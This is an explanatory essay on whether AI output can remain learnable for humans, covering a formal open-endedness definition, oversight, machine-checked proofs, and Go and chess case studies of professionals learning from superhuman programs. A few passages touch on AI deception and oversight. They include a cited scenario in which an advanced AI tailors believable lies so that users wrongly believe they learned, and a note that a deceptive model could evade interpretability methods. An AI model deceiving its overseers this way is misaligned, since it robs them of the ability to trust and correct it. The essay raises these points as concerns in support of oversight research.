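# Whether AI output can stay learnable for people as AI outpaces human understanding

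## What it means to require that AI output be learnable

A learnability requirement is a rule that an AI system's output may be produced, released or used only if people can learn from it. The idea comes from research on open-endedness, the study of processes that keep generating new things without a fixed end point, such as biological evolution and human technology. The requirement matters for AI safety because people who cannot follow what a system makes cannot supervise it well. But AI systems may produce results faster than people can absorb them, or results that people cannot absorb at all. The rule might then delay results, forbid some of them, or remain formally in place without being followed.

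*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, contains the most exact statement of the idea. It argues that an AI able to outdo people at a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended. It defines a system as open-ended for an observer if and only if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact is anything the observer might learn from, such as a proof, a game strategy, a design or a program. The observer may be a person, a group or a machine, and a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another.

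### The definition

Suppose that a system produces artifacts one after another. After seeing the first t of them, the observer forms a statistical model and uses it to predict a later artifact, number T. The loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how far off the prediction is, so a high loss means a surprising artifact. The letter E stands for the average over whatever is random in the system. Novelty is then the condition

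∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: stop the observer's learning at any point t and pick any later artifact T. Somewhere further on there is an artifact T′ that this observer would predict even less well. Learnability is the condition

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that, for any given artifact, an observer who has seen more of the artifacts that came before it predicts it better.

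Hughes and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new, but it cannot understand the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can analyse the designs, but none of them surprise it. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended for expert human players.

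A television that shows only random static does not meet the definition. The observer gradually learns the distribution of the noise and then has nothing left to learn. Nobody can predict any single frame, but averaging the loss removes the effect of pure chance. If someone keeps switching the set to channels with arbitrary, unrelated distributions, every switch may bring something new, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. The learnability condition therefore excludes a case that an earlier definition could allow. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud et al., 2023) required only that a process will always, at some later time, generate something the observer regards as new, so an observer who found each channel new would have had to accept the television as open-ended.

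Real observers also have limited time and memory. Hughes and colleagues give each observer a time horizon and call a system finitely open-ended if it stays novel and learnable up to that horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Limited memory threatens learnability rather than novelty. Someone who reads progressively harder Wikipedia articles will at first find that the earlier ones help with the later ones. Once their memory is full, they start to forget old articles and may lose what they need for new ones. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

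The observer also chooses the loss, and so decides which features of an artifact count. In the same paper's example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and focuses on the methods. The only restriction is that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. This freedom is harmless in theory, but an institution that chose the loss could test people only on superficial features and report that they were learning while they missed the substance.

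### Learning something and keeping up

For example, suppose the loss in predicting artifact T after seeing t artifacts is T − 0.5t. Each artifact is one unit harder to predict than the one before, and each artifact the observer sees lowers the loss on all later ones by half a unit. After the observer has seen 10 artifacts, the loss is 15 on artifact 20 and 16 on artifact 21, and it keeps rising without limit, so the system is novel. After the observer has seen 15 artifacts, the loss on artifact 20 is only 12.5. A longer history lowers the loss on every artifact still to come, so the system is also learnable.

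Suppose the observer can hold only 10 artifacts in memory. For any history longer than that, the loss is T − 5. The loss on artifact 20 is 15 after 10 artifacts and still 15 after 15. Learnability requires the loss to keep falling, so the system is no longer open-ended for this observer, although the system itself hasn't changed. Hughes and colleagues mention a weaker condition, under which a longer history only has to be likely to reduce the loss. This observer fails that condition too, because a history longer than 10 artifacts never reduces the loss further. Compression does help. They suggest that human technology has stayed open-ended for people because people condense what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold.

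The next example gives the observer a full memory again but makes learning much slower by replacing 0.5 with 0.01. Both conditions still hold, because later artifacts are still harder and a longer history still helps a little. Yet the loss on artifact 100 is 99.01 after seeing 99 artifacts, compared with 100 for an observer who has seen none. The loss keeps growing for later artifacts.

| Loss removed by each artifact seen | Loss on artifact 100 after 99 | Loss on artifact 1,000 after 999 |
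|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.01 | 990.01 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each artifact seen reduces the loss by a, the loss on the next artifact is 1 + (1 − a)t. That stays constant only when a equals 1, so even the observer who learned at a rate of 0.5 was falling behind. The definition therefore requires people to learn something, but not to keep up. Requiring them to keep up would take a further clause, such as a fixed upper limit on the loss for the next artifact. The formulas also don't account for how long the observer has to study each artifact, since the count goes up by one whether the next artifact takes a second or a year to arrive.

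### The safety argument

Hughes and colleagues base their case for learnability on informed oversight, which is supervision by people who understand enough of what a system does to judge and direct it. To supervise an open-ended system this way, people need to understand at least part of the significance of its new artifacts. This gets harder as the artifacts become more complex, and may eventually become impossible. The system may then be unsafe, and it also stops being open-ended for people because they can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building should be able to "bring human observers along with it".

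The point about open-endedness is true by definition, and not much follows from it alone. New artifacts keep arriving whether or not people learn from them, and Hughes and colleagues point out that a system people have stopped following may remain open-ended for a machine observer with a better memory. That is why they give human observers priority where safety is concerned. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about oversight, and the formal condition seems too weak to ensure oversight. The observer who learns at a rate of 0.01 satisfies it but would be useless as a supervisor. An observer might also predict artifacts without understanding their significance. For example, a chemist might come to guess quite well what sort of molecule a design system will propose next and have no idea which of the molecules are toxic. The argument from oversight supports requiring that people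 understand enough, and soon enough, but the definition doesn't specify how much or how soon.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition but put more stress on speed. They warn that open-ended systems can generate new artifacts faster than society can interpret, integrate and govern them, and that nobody can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once, a trade-off they regard as built into open-ended search. Their main empirical illustration is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This is a good example of safety work lagging behind growth, but it does not establish that the lag was unavoidable.

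### Checking a result and understanding it

Supervisors might try to check each result without understanding it. This was hardly an option for most of the history of mathematics. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that when human reading was the only way to confirm a proof, understanding came as a by-product of checking. Software can now check a proof without anyone understanding it.

A proof assistant is a program that checks each logical step of a proof that a mathematician or an AI system has written as code. Mathematicians call translating a statement or proof into such code formalization. According to the manual for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does nothing except check proofs. More elaborate programs called tactics help build proofs, but the kernel checks whatever they build, so a bug in a tactic does not get a faulty proof accepted.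 None of this requires anyone to follow the argument. A result is verified but opaque when a check that does not rely on anyone's understanding has shown it to be correct or reliable.

Even a very short proof can be easy to check and hard to understand. In 1990 the mathematician Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime number one greater than a multiple of four is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, exactly three triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) satisfy x² + 4yz = 13: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier supplies a rule that leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged and exchanges the other two. For any prime of this kind, the rule leaves exactly one triple unchanged and pairs off the rest, so the number of triples is odd. The much simpler rule of swapping y and z must therefore also leave at least one triple unchanged, and in that triple y equals z. For 13, that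 triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

A reader can confirm all of this without knowing where Zagier's rule came from. *Beyond World Models* (2025) cites work reporting that many mathematicians verify the proof easily but struggle to understand it. Someone who understands the proof is better able to do things like adapt its idea to another problem. Uptake, the rate at which people come to understand new results well enough to use and extend them, can therefore lag far behind the rate of verification.

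AI has produced the same situation with much larger proofs. In 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the three-dimensional incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a Lean formalization with the proof. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) notes that with proofs like this, people can have every reason to trust the certificate and still lack an illuminating account of the mechanism.

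Even if a machine can check a proof that nobody understands, somebody still has to understand the statement being proved. The Lean manual warns that checking whether a theorem has a valid proof is separate from determining what its statement means. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If an AI wrote a formal version that allowed zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that Fermat's last theorem is false.

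### Bottleneck, ceiling and pretext

A learnability requirement may become a bottleneck when AI produces results faster than people can learn them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, divides solving a problem into stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and eventually including it in textbooks. AI has mostly accelerated the first two, so Tao expects proofs to pile up before the later stages unless policy and culture change. By August 2026, a database of problems associated with Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. AI can also produce solutions for relatively little money, while refereeing depends on volunteers. In a controlled test of models available in May 2026, at least one AI system produced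 an acceptable solution to seven of ten unpublished research problems, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

People cannot learn some results at all, and the requirement rules those results out. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such cases will exist because a fully accurate explanation of an AI's decision may be too long for anyone to survey or too complex for anyone to grasp. He observes that one could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since no one has ever tested that high.

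The IQ argument is not convincing. IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure which ideas a person can reach, let alone what a community can reach over decades with the help of computers. The argument from length is better, but it shows only that one particular explanation is unusable, and a shorter one may exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names the opposing views. Under Explanatory Optimism, people could understand everything about an AI system given enough time and the right tools. Under the Alien Concepts view, some of it would remain incomprehensible to them. Observation may not settle which view is right, because a result that nobody has understood after five years may be beyond people or may only need more time.

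The requirement becomes a pretext when people meet it only in form or invoke it for another purpose. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, described how professors go through the motions of covering the material, set tests that are much easier than what they covered, and then grade on a scale that requires little understanding. Tao worries about proofs that AI has polished until the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, which makes them pleasant to read but hard to learn from. He connects this with Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. If journals demanded a readable explanation with every AI result, they would probably get readable text, whether or not anyone could learn from it. Yampolskiy raises a worse possibility, in which an advanced AI tailors believable lies to what it knows of its users, who would then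 sincerely report that they had learned something. A company that wanted to hold back a result for commercial reasons could also claim that the public needed time to absorb it.

### Pacing, teaching and accepting checked results

One response is to pace new results to human uptake. Sheth and colleagues propose complexity budgets, which would limit how fast or how far successive artifacts may change, so that oversight can keep up. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, takes a milder position. It advises mathematicians choosing among AI tools that preserving the values of their discipline may be worth a delay in obtaining results. Pacing works if people learn more from each artifact when they have longer with it, which would move the 0.01 in the numerical example up toward 1. It does not help with a ceiling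 on what people can learn. Delay also does more harm when the result is a medicine than when it is a theorem.

Teaching aims to help people absorb more of an AI's results without changing how many it produces. Hughes and colleagues suggest building open-ended systems whose goal is to teach their human observers. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe how a large language model could do this. The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offers explanations unprompted, and sets tasks slightly beyond what the user could manage alone. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that the method relies on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work. This is a serious limitation, since the safety argument for learnability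 matters most when nobody is sure that the system is trustworthy.

People could also give up the demand for understanding and accept results that are verified but opaque. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) present the case for this in physics, without endorsing it. The argument is that some AI discoveries may rest on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can communicate to one another but not explain to people, and that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". They reply that models which predict without explaining are harder to supervise, falsify and verify, and have limits that are harder to map.

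The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the check. A proof that Lean accepts is equally reliable whether or not the reader understands it, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Few other fields have a comparable check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a partial substitute for use in what they call the post-comprehension regime, where people can no longer reliably write or grade questions that distinguish between strong AI models. AI critics search an answer for errors, and people rule only on narrow claims that the AI judges cannot settle unanimously, such as whether a counterexample refutes a lemma. If people uphold an objection, the answer is wrong, but if no objection succeeds, they know only that the answer survived these critics, and a stronger critic might still find a flaw.

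### What a learnability requirement has to specify

Thurston wrote that analysing mathematical understanding means considering "who understands what, and when". The same holds for a requirement that AI output be learnable, and what any version of it demands depends on the answers to five questions. Who must learn the output: the people who ran the system, experts in the field, the officials responsible for it, or the public? How much must they learn, given that following a summary, checking a step and extending the result are very different achievements? By when must they have learned it? What help may they use, and may it include help from the AI itself? What may be done with the result before they have learned it?

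Tao's rule of thumb answers most of these questions. He says a result should not be published unless the paper's authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also considers a proof incomplete, even after formal verification, if no human can properly explain it. The authors must therefore learn the result well enough to give such a talk before publication, but the rule does not stop anyone from generating or verifying a proof before then. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. That is a looser standard, because a person could write such a description from an AI's summary and be unable to defend it under questioning. Hughes and colleagues ask only that human observers understand new artifacts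 at least in part, and they do not specify which humans, how much they must understand or how soon.

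## How Go professionals learned from superhuman programs

Professional Go players have spent about ten years learning from programs that beat them, and databases record the moves of tens of thousands of their games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. The Korea Times' *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match* (2026) recalls the match largely for Lee's only win, in the fourth game. Players remember the second game for AlphaGo's move 37, which seemed to break with tradition. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move.

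The match gave professionals only a handful of games to study. They had much more to study after the public release of Leela in February 2017, the first of several strong programs that anyone could run. These programs estimate the chance of winning after each possible move and display the continuation they predict. A player can set up any position, try a move and immediately see how it changes the estimate. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that professionals improved once they could observe the programs' reasoning in this way, and that watching the moves alone had not been enough. This reasoning consisted of numbers and sequences of moves, without any explanation in words.

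### How much professionals improved

In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's top choice. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. For example, if the program's choice would have given a player a 52% chance and the player's own move gave 49%, the move lowered the player's chance by three percentage points. By this measure, decision quality stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to improve after 2016–2017.

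Shin and colleagues also looked in each game for the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. The earlier that move came, the higher the game's novelty score. Novelty rose sharply after AlphaGo's victories. Before them, new moves had on average contributed less to decision quality than familiar ones, but afterwards new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break with traditional strategies and explore, which may have improved their decisions.

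The novelty score shows that players departed from earlier human play, but they may have learned the new moves from a program rather than thought of them themselves. The quality score would also reward imitation, because it comes from a program much like the ones players train with. But these programs beat all human players, so a player whose moves lose less by their estimates is very probably playing better Go.

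Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves from the years around Leela's release. After the release, professionals made fewer and smaller mistakes, and they improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarizes earlier research on Go, puts the gain at over half a percentage point within a year and about two percentage points in less than two years, after which it levelled off. Even two points can matter, because this is the average for a single move and a player may make more than a hundred moves in a game.

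The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. A natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, which the same chess study summarizes, provides better evidence. Korean professionals who were serving in the army and had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The comparison isn't perfect, because military service may also have left less time to practise, but the difference is hard to explain if the whole profession was improving for some unrelated reason.

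### Who gained, and whether play became more uniform

Younger players improved more than older ones, and Choi and colleagues found that less skilled professionals gained more in move quality than the best did. Lee Sedol has the opposite impression. In a lecture reported in Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the 10th Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026), he argued that the top players make better use of AI and that the gaps between professionals have widened. *The More AI Is Used, the More New "Human Moves" Emerge* (Jang, 2026) reports that two months later Lee called the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, the difference between heaven and earth. Lee retired three years after the AlphaGo match, so this comparison is between two generations and is weak evidence about the spread among players active today.

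A second study by the same group, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), gives Lee some support. It examined standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. Professionals had refined these sequences over centuries to give both sides an equal result. After February 2017 many of the favourites quickly fell out of use. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The best tenth of players took up the new patterns more than the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues say this is because the programs do not explain their choices, so a player needs a great deal of prior knowledge to work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it.

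Play in the corners also became much more uniform. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total for about fifteen years, then rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squared shares of all patterns, a broader measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller effect in 118,348 games played by people between 1600 and 2024, focusing on the first two moves of each. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then went back to changing at its earlier pace. Their variety had been shrinking since about 1985 and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before the AlphaGo match, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026),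 a review, draws the lesson that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate AI's effect from the effect of the networks through which it reached players.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because players can place their first stones on the same points as earlier generations did and then play out the corners quite differently. The slow merging of player networks also doesn't easily explain why corner patterns held steady for fifteen years and then concentrated right after Leela's release. The corner data end in 2021, so they don't show whether that concentration lasted.

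### Memorizing moves and understanding them

Uniform play doesn't show how well people learned, because if one pattern really is better, players who understand it and players who have only memorized it will both choose it. Many players say in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests. In an interview the article reproduces, Lee complains about memorizing in particular, saying that Go used to be an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

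A fair amount of evidence supports this complaint. Professionals improved most early in the game, where they can prepare. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on later stages, where games diverge and players can no longer rely on preparation. We would expect players who had memorized the opening to play it quickly, but players who understood it thoroughly would too.

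The middle of a game is a better test, because by then the players are almost always in a position that neither has seen before and could not have prepared. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures the "strategic tension" of such positions. It divides the board into groups of stones and contested areas, and uses KataGo, a strong open-source program, to estimate how an extra stone at a random point would change who controls each of them. Tension is high when control of several areas shifts together, so that a single move can affect them all. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level.

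Modern professionals therefore leave more fights unresolved at once, as the strongest programs do. Better play in general would not explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as rank rises. Professionals also have not simply copied superficial habits such as playing further from the last move. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people adopted a style of whole-board coordination from AI. This conclusion is weakened somewhat because the rise in tension began in 2008, when the available programs were much weaker than professionals, so something else may have started it.

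Playing these positions well is harder than reaching them. In positions where either side still had a realistic chance, Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points of expected score. Professionals after 2016 made errors on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs. The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle game and approached 15% near the end. Fatigue and time pressure probably explain part of this. The tournament programs varied widely in strength, so the comparison may understate the gap between professionals and the best programs.

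The evidence suggests that professionals memorized a great deal and also learned something they could use elsewhere. The top players had an advantage in adopting the new corner patterns, which memory alone would not obviously explain. AlphaGo's published games also helped less than they should have if a stock of good moves had been enough. All of this evidence comes from game records, so the players' reasons can only be inferred from their moves. A professional may have learned to sense reliably when to leave a group undefended without being able to state a principle behind it.

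### How large the gap remains

Go players compare strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the share of games each is expected to win. Beheim notes that no human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, reached 5,185. If the formula holds for a difference that large, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Researchers can measure such a high rating only by having programs play each other, since people would lose nearly every game.

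In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three handicap games against KataGo. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026), Shin began each game with two extra stones on the board, a lead worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he opened with a very long standard corner pattern to use up space and leave the program less room to recover, and he won by 4.5 points.

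Shin also won the deciding game, by 11.5 points. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *World Go No. 1 Comes Back to Beat AI KataGo* gives Shin's lead at the start of that game as 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. Shin therefore lost 7 points of the lead during that game, and had lost about 12 in the other game he won. Kim (2026) reports in *Shin Jin-seo: "I Did Not Beat AI"* that Shin afterwards denied having beaten AI but was sure that the gap had narrowed. The gap may have narrowed, but three games with a handicap can't establish that.

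Playing strength is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Once a program has shown a move and its consequences, a professional may understand why it works and still be unable to find a similar move during a game. Some of the remaining gap is therefore probably due to calculation, and the levelling off after two years does not show that Go contains ideas people cannot learn.

### Why people could learn so much

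Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are fixed, so a lesson from 2018 is still valid in 2026. Players also get immediate feedback, which they never had before. Beheim describes an opening move that was gaining popularity, with a respectable record of wins, until the great player Go Seigen criticized it in 1996. It vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. Players can now use a program to estimate within seconds how much such a move hurts their position. They can repeat the exercise as often as they like at almost no expense, and use their ratings to check whether it is working. People also invented the game, so even AlphaGo's strangest moves concerned territory, capture and the safety of groups, which players had been studying and naming for centuries.

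It would have been easy to meet a requirement that people learn something from the programs' output, but a requirement that they keep up with the programs would have failed from the start. By the end of 2017, AlphaGo Zero was far out of professionals' reach, and they had barely begun to improve. Nobody required them to keep up, so its developers had no reason to wait. Waiting would probably have done harm, because professionals improved after they could use the programs themselves, and withholding the programs until people understood them would have removed the best means of understanding them.

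This argument against pacing depends on the low stakes of Go. A professional who misunderstands a program's move loses a game, and no one has to decide whether the program may act. The same professionals would be poorly placed to supervise a program. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a threatened group alone, its human opponent is almost certain that the program has an answer ready, and does best to avoid the fight. That is sensible in a match, but a supervisor who reasoned this way would tend to let the program's mistakes pass.

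## Chess ideas from AlphaZero taught to four grandmasters

Go professionals improved by studying what programs played, and mostly had to work out the reasons for themselves. In chess, researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford instead searched inside the program AlphaZero for ideas that people did not seem to have, and then taught some of them to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

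*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) divides chess knowledge into what is found only in people, only in machines, or in both. Players usually consult an engine about a particular position or move, so they learn only about the positions they think to check. Schut and colleagues wanted to find some of the machine-only knowledge without deciding in advance what it would look like.

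### Finding concepts inside the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising. The search follows many possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the one it rates best. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a list of weights, or vector, can represent it. To measure how strongly a concept is present in a position, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.

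To find such a vector, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it examined and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in the rejected line. They then look for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strongly present throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so that the vector is more likely to capture one idea than a mixture. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so a working version also needs a margin.)

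AlphaZero sometimes chooses a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and in those cases the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also add rejected lines that branch off later, which makes accidental solutions less likely. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated almost equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move. Any idea that explains the disagreement is probably one that AlphaZero acquired late in its training.

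To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They then measured the rank of its activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, which helps select the move, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The raw board positions had nearly the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games, so the difference didn't come from a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games.

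At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span at least 412 directions that the human games do not. This is some evidence of machine-only knowledge, but it isn't a count of new ideas, because a direction in the activations need not correspond to anything a player would recognise as an idea. The comparison also covers only what the grandmasters played, and a grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely get a chance to use it.

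### Filtering for what is teachable and new

The search produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help a weaker network. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept fits AlphaZero's choice of line. As the pupil, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training, choosing the latest one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the pupil to imitate AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

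After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, pupils trained this way played unseen prototypes as well as versions of AlphaZero that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. They also improved more than pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they did so on random test positions as well as on the concept's own prototypes, so some of the benefit may have come from the prototypes being unusually instructive in general.

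This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter tested the rest for novelty. Schut and colleagues took k basic directions from the human games, written uʰ, and k from AlphaZero's games, written uᵃ. They then measured how closely a weighted sum of each set could reproduce the concept vector:

novelty score = min ‖v − Σβᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The score is positive when AlphaZero's directions reproduce the concept more accurately than the human ones. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 (1.75%) would pass both. The novelty filter was probably lenient. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions should fit them somewhat better even when the idea is old.

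The 97.6% of concepts that were lost may have dropped out for several reasons. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the rule for choosing the pupil: the pupil had to agree with AlphaZero on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. A concept may have dropped out because every saved version agreed with AlphaZero too often, which would make the concept too easy rather than too hard. Other concepts may have dropped out because the pupil did not improve, or because the vector never represented a real idea. The percentage therefore doesn't clearly measure what a network is unable to learn, and it doesn't measure what people are unable to learn, since no person took part at this stage.

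Teaching a network may also differ from teaching people, as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the same study, acknowledges. The network in this study shared AlphaZero's design and part of its training, so it may have learned things that would baffle a person. People, however, can sometimes learn from a few examples and a remark what a network needs far more data to learn. The two filters tested novelty against human games and learnability with a machine, so only a study with people could establish whether the concepts were both novel and learnable for people.

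### The study with grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions and in the top 0.004% of ranked players. In the first phase, each player tried to solve a set of puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players worked at home and, according to the preprint, had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described any concept in words.

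Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

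(The article puts the fourth player's gain at 6 points, but 6 of 16 and 7 of 15 differ by 9.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was the advanced pawn, which left Black's king less protected. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual piece values, and still have the better position. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

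In another position, most players would use a rook to continue attacking the king. AlphaZero withdrew the queen and started moving its pieces to the other side of the board, and this was the only plan that kept White's advantage. The grandmasters called such ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". One found a puzzle very complicated and struggled to understand what to do. Another said, after seeing the solution, that the idea was hard to spot.

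Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what each concept was either. They roughly describe the queen retreat as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. They mapped the connections between the bishop puzzle's concept and named concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They concede that what the examples of this concept have in common may not be obvious. If the grandmasters learned these concepts, they did so from examples, without a stated principle.

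### How much the grandmasters learned

All four players improved, but the study had no control group, such as similar players who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions between the two tests. Schut and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the networks but not for the people. They acknowledge that the first puzzles may only have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they expect this to affect elite players less than others. Luck may also explain some of the gains. Grandmaster 1 had the lowest starting score and gained the most, while grandmaster 4 had the highest and gained the least, which is a common pattern when chance affects the first test.

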